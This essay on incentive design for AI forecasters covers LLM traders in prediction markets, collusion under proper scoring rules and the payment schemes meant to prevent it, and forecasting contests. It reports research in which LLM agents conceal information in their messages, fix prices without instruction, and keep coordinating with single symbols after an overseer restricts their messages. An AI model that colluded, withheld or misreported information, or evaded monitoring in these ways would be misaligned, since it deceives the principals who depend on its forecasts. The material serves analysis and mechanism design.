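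In 15.2% of the Medium markets, the price closed within 0.1 of the wrong answer even though the last trader knew the right one for certain, so these failures did not come from misreading other traders. Successful inference would have earned the traders an average of £25 each per market, but they lost £46 each. The principal gained what they lost, about £138 per market, but often got a bad forecast. Language models also struggle in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, replaced people with language models in these auctions and found that prices approached equilibrium more slowly or not at all.

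In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Medium version, where the models knew the answer, every market closed at the right one. Only 51.4% did so in the Hard version, where the last trader had to infer the answer from the others' prices.

In the Very Hard version, the stronger models were right no more often than the January teams, but they made fewer confident mistakes. The share of markets that closed within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while the share that closed near 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Galanis concludes that more capable models tend to be undecided where less capable ones are confidently wrong. The Hard markets fit this conclusion less well, since 18.8% of the April markets were confidently wrong, compared with 16.0% for the four January teams with the highest scores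 on a general index of model ability.

### Did the traders plan ahead?

Prompting traders to consider later rounds, adding public messages, and lengthening the markets each had no significant effect on accuracy. The starting price had no effect on average, although the worst Very Hard markets did worse when they opened closer to the truth. Galanis also ran 1,728 markets in which he told the traders what he had learned from the first wave, but accuracy did not improve.

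The first of these results is consistent with strategic trading. All four versions use separable securities, so theory predicts that prices will end up correct whether or not traders look ahead. A trader who bluffs early and corrects the price on its last turn leaves the same closing price as an honest one. The test was also too weak in the Hard markets to reliably detect an effect on the median market, even if the prompt had removed the typical error completely.

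The path of the price is more informative. In every version except Very Hard, the traders' signals are unconditionally independent, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that traders should then delay revealing their information. In a nine-round market, the second and third traders should reveal nothing before their last turns. But teams with high ability scores moved the price quickly towards the truth and then left it roughly there, which looks like honest trading at the first opportunity. However, the published price paths combine markets with both prompts, so they do not show whether traders waited longer when told to consider later rounds.

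The messages give more direct evidence of concealment. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public messages 40, though private notes might be longer for reasons other than concealment. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public message revealed the trader's information, withheld it or lied about it. Traders concealed the most in the first round, and more in the three harder versions than in the Easy one. Prompting traders to consider later rounds made no clear difference. Telling traders about the first wave, including the finding that messages did not affect accuracy, multiplied the odds of a less truthful message by about 2.4.

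The timing of disclosures did not fit a plan. A trader has reason to withhold information while it still has trades to come, yet traders revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market ran for nine rounds. Galanis suggests that the models treated multiples of three as possible final rounds, but the third trader always trades in those rounds, so its position in the order may be the real cause. Either way, the third trader revealed more in round 6 of a nine-round market, when it still had a trade left. The first two traders revealed little or nothing extra on their own last turns, which is weaker evidence against planning because a trader neither gains nor loses by disclosing then.

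Withholding information in a message differs from bluffing through a trade because messages are free, whereas a bluff immediately lowers the trader's expected profit. This experiment's measures of deception cover only messages, and a misleading trade may simply be a mistake.

In one published transcript, from a six-round Easy market, the first trader made such a mistake. It correctly worked out a probability of 0.75, but then decided to buy about 534 shares, which would move the price from 0.5 to about 0.995. In its private note, it described this price as "still below my true belief". Given its belief, the trade had an expected loss of about £65, while an honest trade would have had an expected gain of £13. To another trader, this mistake would look the same as a deliberate exaggeration. Evidence of bluffing would have to include a trade against the trader's own belief and a later reversal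 that profits from the others' errors.

### When copies of one model make the same mistakes

A principal may also get a poor forecast from traders who are trying to be honest, if they all make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied LMSR markets with ten agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The agents bet on which of two answers was correct for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each agent stated an answer and its confidence, and a fixed rule turned these into a bet, so the experiment did not test strategy. The agents had no private information, so the market could do little except average out their individual errors.

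The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70. With n agents and a correlation of ρ, the crowd is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4, and since the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows, a thousand would be worth hardly more. The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, against 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 did not help.

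Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, but the higher correlation made additional copies of an agent less useful.

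For the principal, the effect resembles collusion. She appears to have ten opinions that agree, but she learns little from their agreement. The agents, however, have no incentive to agree. If they push the price towards the wrong answer, they lose money as a group, and an agent that noticed the mistake could profit by betting against the rest. A different payment rule may stop agents that collude for profit, but reducing shared errors calls for a more varied set of forecasters. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between agents from different model families, compared with 0.68 within a family. Giving copies of one model distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44.

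*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a financial market and found that agreement between language models moved prices towards fair value faster when their shared information was accurate. But it is risky to rely on a market to correct errors that its traders share. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a market mechanism that handles random individual errors well may not handle correlated ones.

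### Traders trained on profit

The traders in these LMSR experiments followed prompts and had not been trained on their trading profits. Experimenters can prompt a model to maximise profit, but training on profit would reinforce whatever behaviour earned it, including bluffing. Most of the models Galanis tested were small or are now out of date, and developers have since released stronger models than the three he used in April. Better reasoning about other traders could improve the final price, but traders also need it to bluff well.

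Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, did train small language models on trading profit, though in a different kind of market. Every trader except those who traded at random knew the asset's value, so these informed traders had no private information to hide from one another. A market maker raised the price in proportion to total orders, which gave each trader a reason to limit its own order. Tran and Yu used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers and reinforces those that earned more than the group's average.

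Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, learned to order exactly the value given in its prompt. In one version of the market, this earned it 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a price-fixing cartel would earn. But it placed the same orders when it traded alone, and it learned the same rule when training ignored later profits, so the high profits came from a fixed rule that took no account of rivals.

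A second result is more relevant to bluffing. In a pricing game, Tran and Yu set up a rival that kept undercutting the model's price unless the model responded with a costly price war. A price war would have raised the model's profit later, but in each of nine training runs the model started one at most 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, and it never learned the strategy. It did learn when the researchers forced a price war into one in ten of its responses and trained on the results. Bluffing also brings an immediate loss and a later gain, so training on profit may fail to produce it unless the model already bluffs fairly often. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters rarely started price wars either, though larger models might behave differently.

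A principal can also avoid the problem by allowing only one report. In the mechanism proposed by Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model makes one prediction and stakes a wager, w, on it. Its payout is

w × (own score − baseline − c × w),

where the baseline depends only on the other models' reports and c is a positive constant. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy under a strictly proper rule. The best wager is proportional to how far the model expects to beat the baseline, so the principal can use wagers to decide how much weight each forecast gets. Luo and colleagues trained networks to choose wagers from past payouts, and the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from centralised methods. The price of this protection is that models cannot revise their forecasts after seeing what others predict.

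None of these experiments trained language models on profit in an LMSR market where they held private signals and could trade more than once. Tran and Yu studied collusion by copying a running market, forcing one agent to act differently in the copy, and comparing what happened next. The same method could help test for bluffing in such an LMSR market. Researchers could force a trader to make a false trade, see whether the others believed it, and measure whether the trader earned more than it lost. They could then check whether traders trained on profit start to make such trades unprompted.

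## Collusion between forecasters

A principal can avoid the bluffing and delay of a market by collecting one report from each forecaster and rewarding each separately under a proper scoring rule. A forecaster acting alone then does best by reporting honestly, but a group that shares its rewards can get a larger total by lying together.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%, and each loses its squared error under the Brier score. If they report honestly, together they lose 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62 if it rains and 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.22 if it does not. If all three report 60% instead, they lose 0.48 or 1.08. This lowers their total loss by 0.14 whether or not it rains. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives this example of *arbitrage by collusion*, a joint misreport that raises a group's total reward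 whatever happens.

A group's total squared error has two parts: the squared error of its average report, counted once per member, and the squared distances of the individual reports from that average. The second part measures how much the forecasters disagree. It disappears when everyone reports the average, which in this example lowers the total error by 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. Two forecasters who believe 20% and 80% can reduce their total error by nine times as much as two who believe 40% and 60%, because their disagreement is three times as large and the distances are squared.

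### Why any disagreement is enough

*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2011) proves that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event is vulnerable to collusion. Whenever the members of a group disagree, they can all report one particular probability that raises their total reward by the same amount whether or not the event happens.

The tangent lines from the first section show why. Each honest report corresponds to a line that touches the curve G at one point and lies below it elsewhere. The average of the members' lines is also a straight line, and if the members disagree, it lies below the curve everywhere. If we raise this line without changing its slope, it first touches the curve at the probability the group should report. The line has then risen by the same amount at 0 and at 1, so the group's average score rises by that amount whichever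 outcome occurs.

Forecasters with different beliefs can collude by all reporting the same probability, chosen to raise their total score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. Under the Brier score, that probability is the average of their beliefs. Under the logarithmic score, it is the probability whose log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the average of theirs. For beliefs of 40%, 50% and 90%, the logarithmic score gives a shared report of 64.5%, which raises the group's total score by 0.40. Chun and Shachter also prove that groups can gain this way on events with more than two outcomes under the most common proper rules, including these two.

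The members need a way to share the group's gain. If it rains, the forecaster that believed 90% loses 0.16 instead of 0.01, while the other two save 0.29 between them. Without compensation, each member expects a worse score than if it had reported honestly. One possible agreement, used in Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives each member what its honest report would have earned plus an equal share of the gain. Members might lie to one another to receive more under such an agreement. Chun and Shachter find that honesty within the group can be an equilibrium under the Brier score if each member expects the others' average belief to match its own.

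Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects honest forecasts, submits the same aggregate forecast for everyone, and pays each forecaster what its own forecast would have earned. The portal keeps the difference, and it profits whenever its users disagree, even if its operator knows nothing about the event.

### Competition does not remove the gain

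If the principal pays each forecaster separately, she bears the cost of collusion. Zero-sum scoring instead pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. These payments add up to zero, so the forecasters cannot increase their total payment by colluding.

Smaller groups still can. Chun and Shachter prove that any group of at least two forecasters, but not all of them, has an arbitrage opportunity whenever its members disagree. (They subtract the average over everyone, which only rescales the payments.) With n forecasters, a group of c members keeps a fraction

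(n − c) / (n − 1)

of what it would have gained under separate payments. If a fourth forecaster joins the three in the example but stays out of their deal, they gain a third of 0.14, or about 0.047. The fourth forecaster pays for it, which gives honest outsiders a reason to leave. In a large population, the most profitable group contains half the forecasters, since a larger one has too few outsiders to take money from.

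Market scoring rules are also vulnerable to collusion, but Chun and Shachter's proof requires stronger conditions. An outsider must trade before each member of the colluding group, and the outsiders' reports must not depend on what the members do. Chun and Shachter call these conditions "rather strong", since traders in a real market react to the price.

### What the principal loses

The principal may care more about the information than the money. When three forecasters all report 60%, she sees a consensus that does not exist and may decide not to consult anyone else. She cannot give more weight to the forecaster she trusts most, or learn from the outcome which one was best. She also cannot work out their beliefs from their reports. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that any shared report from 54.6% to 63.7% would have guaranteed the three a profit, as would many combinations of different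 reports.

Collusion is benign in one case. If the principal uses the Brier score and wants only the average forecast, a group that colludes by reporting its average still gives her what she wants, though she pays more for it than she would without collusion.

### Neyman and Roughgarden's mechanism

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment scheme could rule out arbitrage. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. With two forecasters, zero-sum scoring is enough, because the only possible group is everyone. For m forecasters and a yes-or-no event, their mechanism, rescaled to fit the Brier score used here, pays each forecaster

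own Brier score − (m − 1)² × Brier score of the others' average report + a × probability which that average gave to the actual outcome.

The constant a must be negative or at least 2(m − 1)². Only the first term depends on the forecaster's own report, so honesty remains a dominant strategy for a forecaster acting alone.

To see what happens to a group, let a forecaster's error be the distance between its report and the outcome. The factor (m − 1)² turns the others' squared average error into the square of their combined error. If e is the forecaster's own error and T is the combined error of all m forecasters, the first two terms become

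(T − e)² − e² = T × (T − 2e).

For a group with c members and a combined error of E, these rewards add up to T × (cT − 2E). Because outsiders' reports are fixed, this total depends only on E, as does the term with a. The members therefore gain nothing by replacing reports of 40%, 50% and 90% with three reports of 60%, because their combined error stays the same.

They could still change their average. Suppose a is negative and they lower it. Their combined error then rises if it rains and falls if it stays dry. Under this formula, a larger combined error always gives the group a larger total reward, so the group gains if it rains and loses if it does not. No change helps in both cases. (The term with a covers a special case in which all but two forecasters give some outcome a probability of zero. Without that term, the remaining two could profit at no risk.)

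A group of colluding forecasters can receive a higher total reward for being wrong, because each forecaster's error raises its partners' rewards by more than it lowers its own.

This makes possible what Neyman and Roughgarden call *expected arbitrage*, a joint lie that raises the group's expected reward in the opinion of every member. Suppose three forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 50%. Leaving aside the term with a, whose expected value is the same either way, each earns 0.75 by being honest. If all three report 100%, each earns 0 if it rains and 3 if it does not, for an average of 1.5. Neyman's thesis has a more extreme example. If all three are certain of rain and a is just below zero, honesty earns each of them almost nothing, while a joint report of 0% earns each of them 3. The only reason this is not ordinary arbitrage is that the lie would reduce their reward if it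 stayed dry, which none of them thinks possible.

The mechanism protects the principal from groups that collude only when a gain is certain. But it gives groups that maximise expected reward a reason to collude even when their members agree, which separate payments do not. An AI system that treats its score as a goal may well maximise expected reward. Neyman also proves that whenever a group can raise its expected total reward, it can divide the gain so that every member expects to benefit.

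Another drawback is the size of the payments. With ten forecasters, the multiplier is 81, so a forecaster's own accuracy can change its reward by at most 1, while the others' accuracy can change it by 81 or more. An earlier mechanism by Rupert Freeman and colleagues has a similar problem. It rules out arbitrage if forecasters must stay a fixed distance from 0% and 100%, but the payments grow exponentially as the principal allows more extreme reports.

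### Does random pairing solve the problem?

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) proposes to end expected arbitrage by randomizing whom each forecaster is scored against. The principal collects all the reports, pairs the forecasters at random, and pays each one its own Brier score minus its partner's. In a second version, the principal arranges the forecasters in a random ring and pays each one its own score minus that of the forecaster before it. Edwards argues that forecasters cannot coordinate their lies if they do not know whom they will be scored against.

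But the proofs do not cover every group. The argument for pairs applies only to deals between two forecasters who end up facing each other, and the argument for rings applies only to groups whose members stand next to one another. Suppose there are four forecasters, and two of them, who think an event has a 20% and an 80% chance, agree in advance to report 50%. Their combined Brier loss falls from 0.68 to 0.50 whether or not the event happens. If the draw pairs them with each other, which has a one-in-three chance, their payments cancel and they gain nothing. Otherwise they gain 0.18 between them, so they never lose and gain 0.12 on average.

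When forecasters in an even-sized group are paired at random, each receives, on average over the draw, its own score minus the average score of the others. That is zero-sum scoring, so Chun and Shachter's theorem applies. Edwards's mechanisms therefore leave open Neyman and Roughgarden's question of whether any strictly proper scheme for three or more forecasters rules out expected arbitrage. Random pairing also makes each payment noisier, because it depends on which partner a forecaster draws.

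| Payment scheme | Can a group that disagrees secure a sure gain? | Can a group that agrees expect to gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Brier scores | Yes | No |
| Zero-sum scoring | Yes, unless it includes everyone | No, but if it includes everyone, lying is free |
| Neyman and Roughgarden, three or more forecasters | No | Yes |
| Edwards's random pairs, on average | Yes, unless it includes everyone | No, but if it includes everyone, lying is free |

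### Copies of one model

A principal who wants several AI forecasts may run one model several times. Copies with the same evidence should hold roughly the same beliefs, so if each is scored separately, their total expected score is highest when all of them are honest. If the copies have different evidence and can share it, their best joint report is the probability supported by their combined evidence. That report is more accurate than any copy could produce alone, but the principal would be wrong to treat the copies as independent.

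Zero-sum scoring is riskier here. Hudson (2024) proposes it in *Joint Scoring Rules* as a way to stop forecasters from steering a principal's decisions. Hudson's argument for honesty is that each forecaster treats the other reports as fixed. Suppose instead that there are two forecasters, and that a single *policy*, the rule by which a model turns evidence into a report, chooses both reports and values the sum of their payments. That sum is

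[S(p₁) − S(p₂)] + [S(p₂) − S(p₁)] = 0,

whatever the two reports are. A policy that believes 70% can report 70% twice or 1% twice and earn the same, so the incentive for honesty vanishes. If the policy has any other reason to prefer one report, however slight, that reason decides what it says.

The incentive for honesty can also disappear when each copy cares only about its own payment. If a copy expects its twin to reason exactly as it does, it will conclude that both will give the same report and that it will earn zero whatever it reports. But if it takes its twin's report as given, it still has an incentive to be honest. When both believe 70% and are about to report 90%, a copy that switches to 70% on its own expects to gain 0.04.

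Training can restore this second point of view. If developers computed one update from the sum of the two rewards, the rewards would cancel and the model would learn nothing. Hudson instead treats the opposing prediction as a constant during each update. In one version, the model competes against a copy of its own prediction. In the other, dropout (random changes inside the network) produces two different predictions, and the model receives a separate update for each. In a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, both versions kept the model from learning to steer the principal. When a model had already learned to do so, the version with two different predictions reduced this behavior faster and further.

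Separate updates work because they reward a copy for deviating from the collusion. They don't help after training, when a model that values the copies' combined score can lie without an update to correct it. With reinforcement learning, the model must also report honestly some of the time during training, or there will be no honest reports to reinforce.

Giving the copies different information restores honesty only if each copy, or each training update, treats the other's behaviour as fixed. A copy can no longer be sure that its twin will match a particular lie, but if the copies value the sum of their payments, that sum is still zero on every question, whatever they report. If each copy values only its own payment but assumes that both follow the same policy, it expects to earn zero on average under any policy they share, as long as their evidence is equally good. Hudson's theorems assume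 that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson names unequal information as a direction for further theoretical work.

Adding an independent forecaster is more effective. With two copies and one outsider, the copies' combined payment is half the sum of their own scores, minus the outsider's score. If the copies agree about the event, honesty is again their best joint policy. The incentive weakens as the ratio of copies to outsiders grows. With nine copies and one outsider, the copies' combined payment rises by only a ninth of any improvement in their total score.

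### Experiments with AI agents in markets

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents concern prices. Typically, language models run competing firms and repeatedly set prices. These are compared with the competitive price, at which no firm could raise its current profit by changing only its own price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an influential series of such experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Their agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Prices were highest when prompts emphasised long-run profit and lower when they mentioned that undercutting could increase sales. The main results also held for newer models. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level.

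*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pricing experiments that tested which conditions matter for collusion, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula behind demand. The researchers varied how far ahead the agents were told to look, how much of their rivals' past prices they could see, and how many agents competed.

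| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The results from the myopic pairs suggest that the high prices depended on agents caring about future profit. The patient agents also stressed the need to avoid price wars in their stated reasoning. But high prices alone do not prove collusion, since Tran and Yu's trading model earned cartel-like profits by following a fixed rule.

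Forecasters would need explicit deals to collude, and experiments that let agents communicate come closer to this. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models, over 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In 10 of the 20 sessions, the sellers could message one another. Another model read the sellers' reasoning and found more attempts at coordination in those sessions, but the sellers did not clearly benefit. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the sellers' total profit was $451 with messages and $613 without, with overlapping uncertainty ranges for both measures.

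Pressure had a larger effect. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to keep up their margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the messages lowered it to $86.24, but with both the threat and the warning it was $96.16. The chief executive's message also said that management was tracking the average price of completed trades, so a seller had reason to hold out for a high price even without a deal. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out another limitation of this market. Each seller can trade only one unit per round, so it gains no extra sales by undercutting the others, and nothing drives the price back to the competitive level.

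The sellers' response to punishment may be more relevant to forecasting. When the overseer detected open collusion, the system limited messages to five characters. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for lower prices. A probability needs only two digits, so this limit would hardly hinder forecasters who wanted to agree on a shared report.

*Sticky Collusion* also tested whether an established arrangement survives when one or both firms are replaced. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, two firms set prices for 30 periods in each of five markets. In three of the markets, both firms settled in a band around the monopoly price. The researchers then copied each of these three markets and continued it for ten more periods with both original firms, with one replaced by a fresh agent, or with both replaced. Across the three markets, both firms stayed in the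 band in all 30 added periods when neither was replaced, in 9 of 30 when one was, and in 1 of 30 when both were. The fresh agents began with prices above the monopoly price, so replacement did not bring back competition.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found no study that records coordination between firms in a live market. It also describes an experiment in which the model with the most faithful stated reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level, so a principal cannot rely on reading a model's reasoning to detect collusion.

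### From prices to forecasts

None of these experiments rewarded agents for probability forecasts, where the incentives are different. A seller that keeps its price high gives up immediate profit because it expects its rivals to keep their prices high later. Forecasters can gain from arbitrage on a single question without relying on future cooperation, but they need a way to share the reward. This is not a problem for copies that value their combined reward. Separate forecasters of similar skill could manage without side payments if they faced many questions, since their individual gains and losses would tend to even out.

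Unequal access to data weakened collusion in the pricing experiments, but among forecasters, different information produces the disagreement that makes arbitrage profitable. A principal who gives her forecasters different evidence to get independent opinions therefore also gives them more to gain from colluding. Collusion in the pricing experiments also broke down with five sellers, whereas under separate payments the forecasters' gain from arbitrage grows with the size of the group.

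The evidence on behaviour carries over best. Language models have coordinated without being told to, used whatever channel remained open, and given more weight to pressure for results than to a warning about oversight. A principal can reduce the opportunity to collude by collecting reports simultaneously and blocking messages between forecasters. That would make it hard for different models to find the average of their beliefs, but copies of one model can settle on the same lie without communicating.

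## Prizes for the best forecaster

Organisers of forecasting contests usually rank entrants by score and reward those at the top, rather than paying each entrant according to their score. Entrants can then improve their chances of a reward by forecasting dishonestly, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance. The principal gives a prize to the one with the better Brier score and settles ties with a coin toss. If both report 60%, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, it has the better score whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 60%. The misreport worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

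If the event happens, a report of 100% beats a rival's 60%, and it also beats 61% or 99%. The size of the winning margin doesn't matter, so whatever the rival reports, 100% gives the forecaster at least as good a chance of winning as any other report. If both forecasters work this out, both report 100%, and the principal learns only that each thought the event more likely than not.

Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters care about both their score and a bonus for being the best. The more accurate report then differs from the one more likely to win, and forecasters who compete for rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Even a tiny bonus can change what they report. If the forecasters in the example also received their Brier scores in dollars, any prize above a tenth of a cent would make reporting 61%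 more attractive than reporting 60%.

With more entrants, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening and three forecasters report 50%, 90% and 10%. The forecaster that reports 50% is exactly right, but one of the others always scores better. It could win half the time by reporting 0% or 100% instead.

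Contestants have used such strategies. In 2017, Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions, ran a contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggeration does not always hurt the principal. Witkowski and colleagues mention a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. But they point out that some ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

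### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot always be strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Once the other reports are fixed, a forecaster's report on a single event can have only four results: it always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, many must have the same result, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest report to others with the same result. A lottery avoids this problem because the chance of winning can change gradually with the report.

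The principal might try making each forecaster's chance proportional to its score. This fails because the total of all the scores depends on the outcome, so the same score buys a better chance when the others do badly. Witkowski and colleagues instead adapt zero-sum scoring. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so it has the best chance of winning if it maximises its own expected score. In the example with two forecasters, reporting 60% gives a 50% chance, 61% gives 49.995%, and 100% gives 42%.

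For a contest with many events, the principal can average these probabilities and hold one draw. Honesty remains the best strategy even if the events are related, but even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, or 2% with 100 entrants. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, which holds a separate lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honesty is strictly best as long as forecasters also treat the events as independent.

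The required number of events can be very large, because even a perfect forecaster loses most of the lotteries and a bad one may get lucky. Frongillo and colleagues show that it grows at least as fast as n log n. They get around this by allowing slight dishonesty. Their rule, *multiplicative weights*, gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to

e^(η × total score),

where η is a small positive number. If η is small enough, the chance of winning is almost a linear function of the score on any one event, so a proper score keeps the best report close to the belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

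The table applies their formulas to a contest with 100 forecasters. It shows how many events are enough to give at least a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Accuracy is 1 minus the average squared difference between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

| How the principal picks the winner | Sufficient number of events | Reports |
|---|---|---|
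| Highest score | 1,520 | Assumed honest |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | Within 0.01 of belief |
| One lottery per event | 444,000 | Honest |

These numbers come from worst-case proofs, so real contests may need far fewer events. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of events needed by only a constant factor, but in this example that factor is about 100. Kaggle's 2017 contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events, so neither guarantee would have covered it.

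### Do more questions make honesty pay?

Most organisers still give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking enough questions does not in general make this harmless, though many people assume it does because luck should average out.

In their counterexample, one expert knows the probability of every event, and the other forecasters know nothing and believe 50% each time. Suppose that one outcome of each event has an 80% chance and the expert knows which. If it honestly reports 80% and the others report 50%, it wins as long as fewer than 35% of the events go against it. Reporting 65% instead raises that limit to 42.5%, which in a contest with ten events raises its chance of winning from 88% to 97%. Monroe and colleagues call this *hedging*,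 because the expert gives up some expected score for a better chance of winning.

They prove that contests like this have no equilibrium in which everyone reports close to honestly, however many events there are. The benefit of hedging becomes very small as the number of events grows. With 100 events, the expert would already win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest, so even a modest payment for accuracy would outweigh that benefit. But without such a payment, the expert still prefers a large misreport.

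Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two forecasters stay nearly honest. Each must be uncertain about how their scores will differ and must put their own chance of winning between about 20% and 80%. The difference in scores must also vary smoothly enough for the paper's approximation to work. The bound on the largest misreport for any event then shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

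Adding more events can also break these conditions. In a long contest, even a slightly better forecaster is almost certain to win, so the race is no longer close. The result therefore applies best to contests short enough for the best forecaster to have a serious rival. With several strong entrants, each has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to remain attractive.

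In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and 30 other entrants. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it was honest, 16.2% with the most effective distortion they found for one question, and 17.3% when it could distort two. After about ten questions, the incentive to distort a single one was much weaker.

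### Experts who want influence

Forecasters may also compete over time for influence. Poll aggregators, for example, give more weight to pollsters with good records. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers study experts that want the highest expected weight. After each event, the aggregator multiplies an expert's weight by a number that depends on its report and the outcome. Such an expert will be honest exactly when this multiplier is a proper scoring rule.

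A multiplier based on squared error passes this test, but one based on absolute error does not. Absolute error is equivalent to the linear rule from the first section, so an expert that believes an event is 60% likely does best to report 100%. When Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote their paper, the website FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

The misreports can make the aggregator much less accurate. Suppose it always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it. If the experts are honest, its total absolute error is at most about twice the best expert's in the long run. If they exaggerate to gain weight under the standard rule, the aggregator can't guarantee less than four times the best expert's error. Updating the weights with a different, proper multiplier restores honesty and lowers the bound to about 3.4 times.

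Under a proper multiplier, experts who disagree can use the arbitrage described by Chun and Shachter to increase their combined weight whatever happens. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also claim that groups cannot benefit from collusion under such a multiplier, but they add up each member's expected weight according to that member's own beliefs. Their claim therefore fails for a developer that controls several experts and cares about their total influence.

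An expert may care about its *share* of the total weight, since this is often its chance of being followed. In that case, a proper multiplier no longer guarantees honesty, because the total also depends on the outcome. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, solved this for myopic experts by borrowing from betting mechanisms. Experts in effect stake their weight against one another, and the total stays fixed. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes the general principle that if an expert's next share is a linear function of its own proper score, honesty maximises both.

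Experts who look further ahead might sacrifice weight now to gain more later. Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights keeps these experts nearly honest too, however much they value each future round. The aggregator also scores almost as well as if it had always followed the best expert's beliefs. With ten experts and a million rounds, its average score is at most 0.01 worse on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the proof treats the other experts' reports as fixed, so it does not cover bluffing.

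### How AI leaderboards rank forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, known as bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on up to 297 questions, with $50,000 in prizes for outside developers (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus ranked the bots by the sum of their *peer scores*, which compare a bot's forecasts with those of the other entrants. A payment proportional to such a score would reward honesty, but a reward for placing first would not.

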